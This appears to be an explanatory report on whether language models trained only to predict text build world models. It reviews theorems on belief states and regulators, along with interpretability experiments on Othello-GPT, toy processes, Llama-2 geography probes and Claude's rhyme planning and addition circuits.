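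Nobody could build such a table for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible contexts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them, and real models use contexts far longer than 20 tokens. Most of those contexts are nonsense, but even the sensible ones far outnumber those a network could store. A network therefore has to compress, treating many different contexts the same way.

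A predictor can sometimes compress its beliefs by using the structure of whatever produced the text. Suppose ten independent processes, each with three hidden states, contribute to one text. They have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, so a belief state over them takes 59,048 numbers (the probabilities sum to 1, so the last one follows from the rest). If the beliefs about the ten processes start out independent and each token reveals what each process contributed, a predictor can instead keep a separate two-number belief for each process, or 20 numbers in total, without losing any information. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that a similar saving is possible even when two processes respond to each other. A network that divided its memory this way would have something close to a separate model of each process.

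But a collection of shortcuts is also compression. For the Zero-One-Random process, one could predict 1 after "00", 0 after "11", and give even odds otherwise. Whenever these rules give a definite prediction, it is correct. Their average loss is 0.46 nats, halfway between the loss from knowing only the overall frequencies and the loss from perfect prediction. They use only the last two tokens and don't track the state of the process. The size of the table therefore rules out plain memorisation, but it doesn't show whether a network has compressed its training text by modelling the world or by collecting many rules like these.

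### Worlds that text cannot tell apart

Even a perfect predictor need not represent the mechanism that produced its text. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same process. The random bit in the example might come from one fair coin, or from someone choosing between a red coin and a blue one, both fair. The colour never affects a token, so it can't be inferred from the text, and representing it wouldn't improve prediction. The theorem identifies the most economical description for prediction, which may be quite unlike the actual mechanism.

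Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two parallel streams of symbols, however they arose, can be described as the behaviour of two agents responding to each other. Being able to describe a dialogue this way is therefore no evidence that two people took part in it, since a novelist may have written both sides.

Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind the text can thus hold only for features of reality that affect what someone might write. That still includes an enormous range of facts, because people write about experiments, measurements and each other's mistakes. But if people in two different worlds would write the same things with the same frequencies, next-token prediction does not favor a model of one world over a model of the other.

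### Predictors that are not perfect

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems assume that the predictor knows the exact probabilities of sequences of every length, that those probabilities don't change over time, and that the predictor uses only the past of the process. The first two assumptions don't hold for language models, which learn from a finite sample of text in languages that keep changing. Shai and colleagues expect the framework to extend to processes that change, but say that the effect of imperfect prediction needs further work. They also argue that a transformer with the lowest possible loss would need vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are hidden states in the smallest process that could generate its training text. Natural language would require more dimensions than any real model's vectors have, so if transformers keep belief states about ordinary text at all, they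 must compress them and lose some information.

A low average loss shows that a model's predictions reflect common, sharp distinctions. It shows very little about rare ones, such as the sign in the middle of an unusual proof, because they barely affect the average.

So the theorem doesn't directly imply anything about a predictor that is only nearly perfect. Such a predictor might have most of the causal states and merge a few, or it might have features of a different kind that give similar predictions on most text. Which of the two results from training is an empirical question.

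### Must a good regulator be a model?

People who argue that success requires a world model often cite an older theorem about control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that acts on a system to control an outcome, as a control tower does with the traffic around an airport. They counted regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, meaning that the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event in the system with the same action.

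To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with action A and sometimes with action B, and the two lead to different outcomes. If it more often chose the action that leads to the more common outcome, the distribution of outcomes would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them and do equally well.

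The remaining rule assigns an action to each event, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system. But a rule that assigns the same action to every event also qualifies. A reader commenting on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tried to clear the rubbish would sometimes fail, making the outcome uncertain. A regulator that did nothing would reliably leave the streets full of rubbish, so it would achieve the lowest possible entropy and count as a good regulator with a model of the city. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means keeping the outcome regular, as Conant and Ashby explicitly define it. That is true, but it makes the theorem much weaker than its title suggests. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition of a model covers systems that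 have no internal model, so the theorem provides no evidence that an optimal agent needs one. Conant and Ashby themselves accept that more complicated regulators can be just as successful without being models.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a repaired version of the theorem, in which the regulator receives some information about the system and can store only a summary of it. A second input later determines the regulator's task, and it must act using only that input and the summary. Suppose the tasks are so varied that any difference in what one should believe about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Then an optimal regulator has to store the full probability distribution over the system's states, given what it first observed. If it stores nothing superfluous, it stores exactly that distribution.

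This is very close to a belief state, with later text in place of the second input. It explains in general terms why varied demands favour a model of the whole system over a set of prepared responses. But the repaired theorem still assumes optimal behaviour, and it concerns what information the summary contains, not how the summary is organised. Wentworth wrote in the comments on his post that he was more interested in the further question of when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system.

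### Agents that pursue goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more demanding result about agents in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their agent receives a goal, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as the steps of a repair, and can also offer alternatives, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

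The agent's choices then reveal its environment. Suppose a robot has the goal of pushing a sticky door 100 times so that it opens either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and its first action commits it to one of the alternatives. A competent robot will choose the likelier one. By moving the threshold up and down and watching where the choice switches, an outsider can estimate how often the door opens without ever pushing it. Richens and colleagues give a general procedure based on either-or goals, and prove that its estimate P̂ satisfies

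|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for depth 10,001. Even if the agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9), the error at depth 10,001 is at most about 0.022, so greater depth can make up for a lot of failure. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent need not know much about such events.

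The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove separately that such an agent can be optimal even though we can infer nothing definite about these probabilities from its choices. An agent must have information about the probabilities when its goals are long sequences of subgoals.

They also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are competent on average but not at every goal, though such a small environment is a very easy case.

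The original theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of full observation, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Both results establish that this information is present in the agent's behaviour across goals. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem too. Competence at many goals in one environment also doesn't settle what causes what. If two features change together, the same probabilities usually fit either one causing the other. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt found that an agent needs a causal model to adapt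 to a sufficiently large range of changes in its environment.

The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that has only been pretrained, because such a model has no goals. Its probabilities describe how text continues, not the effects of actions in the world. The result is more relevant after post-training, when developers train a model to carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, in which it acts and observes the consequences. If the model succeeds at a wide enough range of these tasks, its behaviour must contain accurate information about what its actions do in that environment. The theorem doesn't establish how much of this information came from predicting text and how much from the later training.

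## What has been found inside small networks trained only to predict?

It is hard to check whether a language model tracks the state of the world behind a paragraph from the internet, because nobody can write down what that state is. Researchers therefore train small networks on data from programs they wrote themselves, so they know the true state at every step and can compare it with the network's internal activity. The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello.

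### A network that saw only lists of moves

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript of the game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs.

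Suppose black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it white. Black may now play D3, because that traps D4 between D3 and D5. The discs on D4 and D5 have both changed colour since the start, but neither square appears in the transcript so far, "C5 C4".

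In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on such transcripts. (Three of them later wrote the definition of a world model that this report relies on.) Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting vector, so the network began with no information about the board, such as that C4 lies next to D4. One version used about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of them held back for testing, and another used 20 million games of random legal moves. Random games have no strategy to imitate, so predicting them well means identifying which moves are legal.

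The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move as the most probable next move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%. This rules out the explanation that the network had memorised whole games, but it may still have seen some of the same positions in training, because different openings can lead to the same position.

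### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Their nonlinear probe, a small two-layer neural network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares at best. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% on an untrained network. A linear probe misclassified at least 20.4% even on the trained network. The need for a nonlinear probe complicated the result, because such a probe can do some of the computing itself, although its failure on the untrained network suggests that it wasn't doing most of it.

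Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe does work if it sorts the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the current player's point of view. The rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where. With these labels the linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for black and white. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify discs by colour, as a person would describe the board. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single weighted sum can turn the network's code into colours.

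Probes alone can't show that the network uses the board, so both groups also edited the network's activity. Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its computation, adjusted its activity until their probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and let the network finish. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a vector in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to the activity at every layer.

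If the altered board has N legal moves, those should be the network's N most probable moves. The researchers counted every illegal move in the network's top N and every legal move missing from it. The "no edit" column of the table compares the unedited network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

| Change to the board | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, after edit |
|---|---|---|
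| One disc, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc removed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Each wrong move takes the place of a right one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 cases. The unedited network got more than one move wrong per case. The results for unreachable positions are the most persuasive. No legal game leads to these positions, so the network can't have learned from its training data which moves follow them, yet it predicted the moves that the rules of Othello would allow.

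### Other networks and smaller amounts of data

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, the largest with seven billion parameters. After the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, so legal play isn't peculiar to the first network. Learning to play legally took a great deal of data, however. After 2 million random games, versions without earlier training on language still chose illegal moves 8% to 16% of the time. Earlier training on language did not reliably help and often made the models worse.

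The models did worse when Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves at once, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% even after full training. This is hard to explain if a model represents the board accurately, because the second move should then be nearly as easy to predict as the first.

Yuan and Søgaard argue for a shared board representation mainly by comparing the models with each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's internal vectors to another's and found similarities between 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence than the probes, but it seems weaker to me than they claim, because the comparison doesn't involve the true board.

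The models in it had also seen only 20,000 games each, and they chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time in random games. Two such models could resemble each other simply because both keep track of the move number.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a result by Vafa and colleagues, who found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games does not treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The championship games are less varied than the random games used to train the other version, and the random games outnumber them by about 180 to 1, so the difference in results may come from the quantity of games, their variety or both.

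### One algorithm or many local rules?

The probes and edits don't show how the network works out the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked at individual neurons, the simple units inside each layer, and found many rules that apply to only a few squares. One is roughly "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the wrong player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

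Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Still other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has a large collection of independent rules rather than a compact algorithm, though they could not rule out an algorithm working alongside the rules.

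The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. The obvious way to work out an Othello position is to replay the game, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't build each board from the previous one, because the finished board appears only in the late layers and the early layers can't read it. Rules that work in parallel and correct each other are a way around these limits.

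In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activity. In one late layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's play largely intact, while removing them damaged it badly.

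They then chose a pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. On average, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 where that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern did. The rules therefore partly explain how the network recognises legal moves. But the probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of the relevant cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same moves. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Short rules about a few squares don't capture these circuits.

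The network's errors also fit a collection of imperfect rules. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. (The 0.01% above counts only the most probable move.) A program that followed the rules exactly would not get worse as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues had already found that their probes become less accurate near the end. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may be using shortcuts late in the game, since most empty squares on a nearly full board are legal moves anyway. Editing the network's internal board still changes its late-game predictions (see the last row of the table), so any shortcuts work alongside that board.

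Cao and colleagues also fed the network illegal moves. Linear probes could tell these from legal moves and could distinguish three kinds of illegal move, namely placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that traps nothing, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. A cruder detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures only how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results show that the network's activity carries information about the rules, but Cao and colleagues leave to later work whether the network uses that information.

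### Can many local rules make a world model?

"World model" and "bag of heuristics" are compatible explanations because they answer different questions. Li and colleagues asked whether the network represents the board and uses that representation, while Lin and colleagues asked how the network computes it. The alternative to a world model would be a set of rules that predict the next move directly from the list of moves, without representing the board. The edits are strong evidence against this alternative, because changing one square in the network's activity changes the predicted moves wherever that square matters, even in positions that never occur.

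Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy. When they erased the directions the probe used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three options. The network therefore seems to have only one linear copy of the board at the layer they probed, and they interpret the network's rules as operating on this copy.

Othello-GPT has a world model by the definition given earlier. A simple function can read the board from the network's activity, an equally simple function cannot read the colours from the list of moves, and changing the board encoded in the activity changes the output. The definition does not require an elegant method. One reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if they ran in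 parallel.

The local rules matter more for functional understanding. Someone who knows how trapping works can immediately play Othello on a 10-by-10 board, but a network with separate detectors for each square would have none for the new squares. Such a network can track a position accurately without having the rule in the general form a person would state.

### Belief states in the shape of a fractal

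The moves in an Othello game determine the position exactly, but most text leaves the reader uncertain about the situation that produced it. The theorem about belief states covers this more general case, and Shai and colleagues tested it on small transformers. Their main experiment used a process with three hidden states, called A, B and C here after the token each usually emits. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

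An observer of this process is never certain which state it is in. After one A, the probability of state A is 85%, and after a second A it is 97%. After "AB", the probabilities of A, B and C are about 36%, 59% and 5%, and after "BA" the probabilities of A and B are swapped. Each belief, meaning a set of these three probabilities, can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. A new token moves every point of the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle nearer one of the corners. Repeating this produces triangles within triangles, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

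Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal in advance, then trained a transformer only to predict the next token. Its internal vectors each had 64 numbers, and the researchers used linear regression to look for a plane in that 64-dimensional space on which each text would lie at the point for its correct belief state. The pattern on the plane they found closely resembled the predicted fractal, and it emerged gradually during training.

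A regression on 64 numbers might produce an interesting shape from almost anything. To check this, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which text belonged to which point. The regression then placed every text near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%.

This first result is less surprising than it looks. In this process, the probability that the next token is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state A), and the same holds for B and C. Anyone who knows the correct next-token probabilities can therefore calculate the belief state. A good predictor has to produce those probabilities, so the fractal alone can't show that the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token.

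The second process can. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third, so it matters only later, like the difference between "01" and "10" in the Zero-One-Random process.

An observer of this process can have 36 belief states. For each pair, Shai and colleagues compared the distance between the two states in the network's activity with the distance between the true belief states. The two distances correlated strongly, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Distances in the network's activity matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network represented differences between belief states that made no difference to its next prediction.

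This whole arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activity of all the layers, presumably because the last layer needs only the information for the next prediction and can drop the rest. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many numbers to work with, and the shuffled control they report is for the first process, so the evidence here is good but less tightly controlled. They did not edit the belief states or test whether the network updates them by anything like Bayes' rule, so whether it uses them is less certain than in Othello.

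### A map that the next step doesn't require

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the information needed to predict a walker's next step with the information needed to predict the rest of its walk. The walker moves left, right, up or down on a grid and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. Its position and the time together contain everything that helps predict the rest of the walk, but predicting only the next step often requires less. In one version, obstacles to the left and right of the starting square and two other squares mean the walker can only go up or down from them. The next-step probabilities are identical on all three squares, but the probabilities of later steps differ.

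The transformers reached the lowest possible loss. A linear readout could recover position and time from their activity immediately after the first attention block, which gathers information from earlier tokens. Networks trained on different versions of the world had very similar activity at this point. Later layers then turned this shared representation into the next-step probabilities for each version.

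One of the readable quantities is the position divided by the number of steps taken, which is the average of all the moves so far. An attention block that gives every earlier move equal weight computes this average. The map may therefore appear because a transformer can compute it easily, not because predicting the next step requires it. The recurrent networks in the study support this explanation. They also reached the lowest possible loss and had to track the same state, but they showed no separate stage in which the map was laid out. The experiment does not test generalisation. There are only 4⁷ = 16,384 possible walks of seven steps, so the networks could have seen nearly all of them in training.

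Recurrent networks can represent belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a project in which Keenan Pepper found the predicted arrangement in recurrent networks for the same two processes they had used with transformers.

### From "can" to "must"

Othello-GPT alone is enough to refute the claim that a network trained only to predict can never learn more than surface statistics. It formed an internal representation of the board, though nobody gave it one or rewarded it for having one, and its predictions depend on that representation.

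These experiments give several reasons to doubt that accurate prediction must produce a world model, a claim that would have to hold for every accurate predictor. The championship network chose legal moves about 95% of the time without treating identical boards alike. The recurrent networks predicted the grid walks as well as the transformers did but organised the information differently. The hand-built transformer mentioned earlier predicts the two-bit process perfectly without arranging belief states linearly, so that arrangement must come from training and not from the task alone.

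The toy worlds also make the network's job unusually easy. Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters for a board of 64 squares, is so large for its task that it has room for thousands of special rules, which a language model with far more to learn might not. The limit on dimensions that Shai and colleagues describe for natural language also applies to board games, but Othello-GPT avoids it by representing each square separately. It can do this because the position is never in doubt and the board, unlike ordinary text, has a fixed list of parts. Two numbers per square are enough to separate "mine", "yours" and "empty", so the whole board takes 128 numbers, and the network's vectors have 512.

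## Do large language models build such models from ordinary text?

Ordinary text has no board to compare with a network's internal activity. Some researchers who study large language models therefore pick a fact already on record, such as where a city is or whether an event is possible, and look for it inside the model. Others start from a single output and trace the computation that led to it.

### A map of the world

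Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the models 39,585 place names, such as "Caspian Sea", and recorded the internal vector at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe on some of the places and used it to predict the latitude and longitude of the rest. These were base models with no post-training, so any geographic information the probe decoded came from next-token prediction.

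The probe accounted for 88% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.88) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Similar probes recovered the years in which historical figures died and the release dates of songs, films and books. Probes did much worse on places within New York City, accounting for 36% of the variation even for the largest model.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could produce this map even if the model didn't have one. Suppose the model has a separate signal for each country, such as "is in France". The probe could learn to multiply each signal by that country's average latitude, which would put every French town near the middle of France. The model would then represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would supply where the countries are.

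To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% when the country was in the probe's training data and 16% when it was left out. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned the features the probes extract, and noted that it doesn't rule out a hierarchy of regional signals.

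### How much geography is in word counts?

A second objection is that the text already contains the map in a simple form. Places near each other share languages, weather and institutions, so people describe them with similar words. Li and colleagues define a world model as something that must be learned, and they mention these maps as a case where researchers have yet to show that the maps were learned.

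Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much this explanation accounts for. He repeated the place and date experiments with static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector summarising which words occur near it. For names with several words, he averaged the vectors. He also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. Neither method uses a network that reads the name in context.

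| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

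The article vectors match Pythia, an older open language model, on R², but Pythia's typical error is half as large. For years of death, the vectors also match Llama-2 (R² of 0.80 and 0.82). The high R² values for coordinates are less impressive than they look, because most of the variation is between countries. Guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96, better than any of the models. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average coordinates of the missing places.

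Some of his other results favour the language models. The average of the vectors that enter Llama-2 for a name's tokens predicts latitude with an R² of only 0.53 and longitude with 0.60, while the middle layers reach 0.88 for both. The network therefore does more than pass on geography that was already easy to read from its input. Barenholtz also removed all the linear information about countries from Llama-2's activity and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe could still order places within a country, with a correlation of about 0.54. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlation fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, so the word vectors account for only part of this finer ordering.

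Barenholtz's results show that a successful probe is weak evidence for a world model unless it clearly beats word vectors on the same items. By that standard, Llama-2 encodes good information about countries and rough information about where places lie within them. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models. He tested no transformer larger than 7 billion parameters, and the article vectors have an unfair advantage because someone has already specified which Paris is meant.

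### Why word counts contain circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word counts contain this structure. For two words i and j, let P(i, j) be the probability that they occur near each other and P(i) and P(j) their separate probabilities. Word vectors approximately reproduce the score

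M(i, j) = ln [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. More precisely, multiplying two words' vectors together number by number and adding up the results should give their score.

For months, this score depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. As a simplified example, take the four seasons and suppose the score is 2 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. If each season gets only two numbers, the best fit is four vectors of equal length pointing in four directions, with winter opposite summer and spring opposite autumn. This gives scores of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The seasons now lie in order around a circle, although nothing in the method specifies that the year is a cycle.

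Karkada and colleagues prove that whenever the score depends only on the distance between words on a regular cycle, the word vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair forms a circle. Years of history instead form an open curve, and US states form a distorted map. The same shapes appear in language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) separately found curved structures for dates and places in Llama-2.

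The circle of months survives even when the researchers delete every count of two months occurring together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also more common at certain times of year, so "December" and "January" still occur near similar words. This makes the two explanations hard to separate. The circle comes from the statistics of words, but those statistics are shaped by real seasons, which influence a large part of the vocabulary at once. A model that compresses these statistics will represent the seasons whether or not it does anything more sophisticated. Word counts can't provide information that depends on the particular text, such as who bought what from whom.

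### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lepori, Hu and colleagues asked whether language models distinguish four kinds of event. Cooling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because "yesterday" isn't the kind of thing one can use to cool a drink.

For pairs of such sentences, the researchers subtracted a model's internal activity at the final full stop of one sentence from its activity at the final full stop of the other. Averaging many of these differences gave a direction from, say, improbable to impossible. They then took new pairs of sentences and checked which sentence lay further along it. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), this worked about 85% of the time even for the most similar categories,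 such as improbable and impossible, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The directions also worked on kinds of sentences that weren't used to derive them. Directions based on violations of physics helped identify biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. They also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". These sentences contain the same words, so averaging static word vectors gives the same result for both and can't explain how the directions distinguished them.

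The probability a model gives a sentence is a less reliable guide. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions under which every model they tested did worse than chance, giving impossible sentences higher probabilities than merely unlikely ones. In one impossible sentence, a car was given a parking ticket by "the brake", a word closely related to cars. The directions of Lepori and colleagues also worked on sentences with this kind of misleading association. A model can therefore contain information about what is possible that its next-token probabilities don't clearly show, because those probabilities also reflect which words tend to go together.

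The directions also reflect disagreement between people. Lepori and colleagues used a sentence's position along three of the directions to predict how many people would call the event it described possible. The table gives some results for Gemma-2, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters.

| "Someone is about to…" | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from the sentence's probability |
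|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These percentages come from a small statistical model, not from the language model itself. The researchers fitted the small model to people's answers about other events, using the directions as its input. The agreement shows that borderline events lie between clear cases inside the language model, but people's answers determine how that position is converted to a percentage.

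Evidence that the models use these directions is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues pushed a small Gemma model towards "impossible", it completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" or "video game" instead of "spoon". They tried this on 30 sentence openings in two models and measured how unlikely the new text was under the unmodified model. Disrupting a model in any way could also make its text less likely, and some of the completions were fragments. The direction between improbable and impossible is also hard to interpret, because it is correlated with whether a sentence is grammatical and makes sense. The study gives good evidence that models distinguish events by plausibility, but it doesn't show that they represent why some events, such as fire cooling a drink, are impossible.

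### Changing one concept inside Claude

Anthropic has intervened more extensively on its own Claude models. Its researchers look for *features*, directions in a network's activity that each correspond to something recognisable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present.

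When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature works somewhat like a human concept, because it connects many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model writes. The intervention shows that the feature can control the output. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's usual range, so the result reveals less about how Claude uses the feature in an ordinary conversation. A feature for one bridge is also only part of a world model, since it doesn't track how a situation changes.

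### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and drew diagrams of which features raised or lowered others on the way to an output. They then checked the diagrams by changing features in the original network.

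In one experiment, Claude was given the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". Claude had therefore chosen the last word first and then picked earlier words that led to it. The procedure is general, since it also works for a word the researchers chose. People tend to assume a next-token predictor can't plan like this, but it makes sense as a way to predict poetry, because someone who has thought of the rhyme can better predict the words before it.

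To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other looked up the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in text, but the diagrams did not show that method.

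Claude adds these numbers using a mixture of a general method and shortcuts. Looking up the last digit is like using a memorised addition table, and it works for every pair of numbers with those endings. The same features were also active when Claude had to work out the year of a numbered journal volume, although the text contained no explicit addition problem. But a rough estimate that works for two-digit numbers may not be accurate enough for longer ones, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude has a method that works for numbers of any length.

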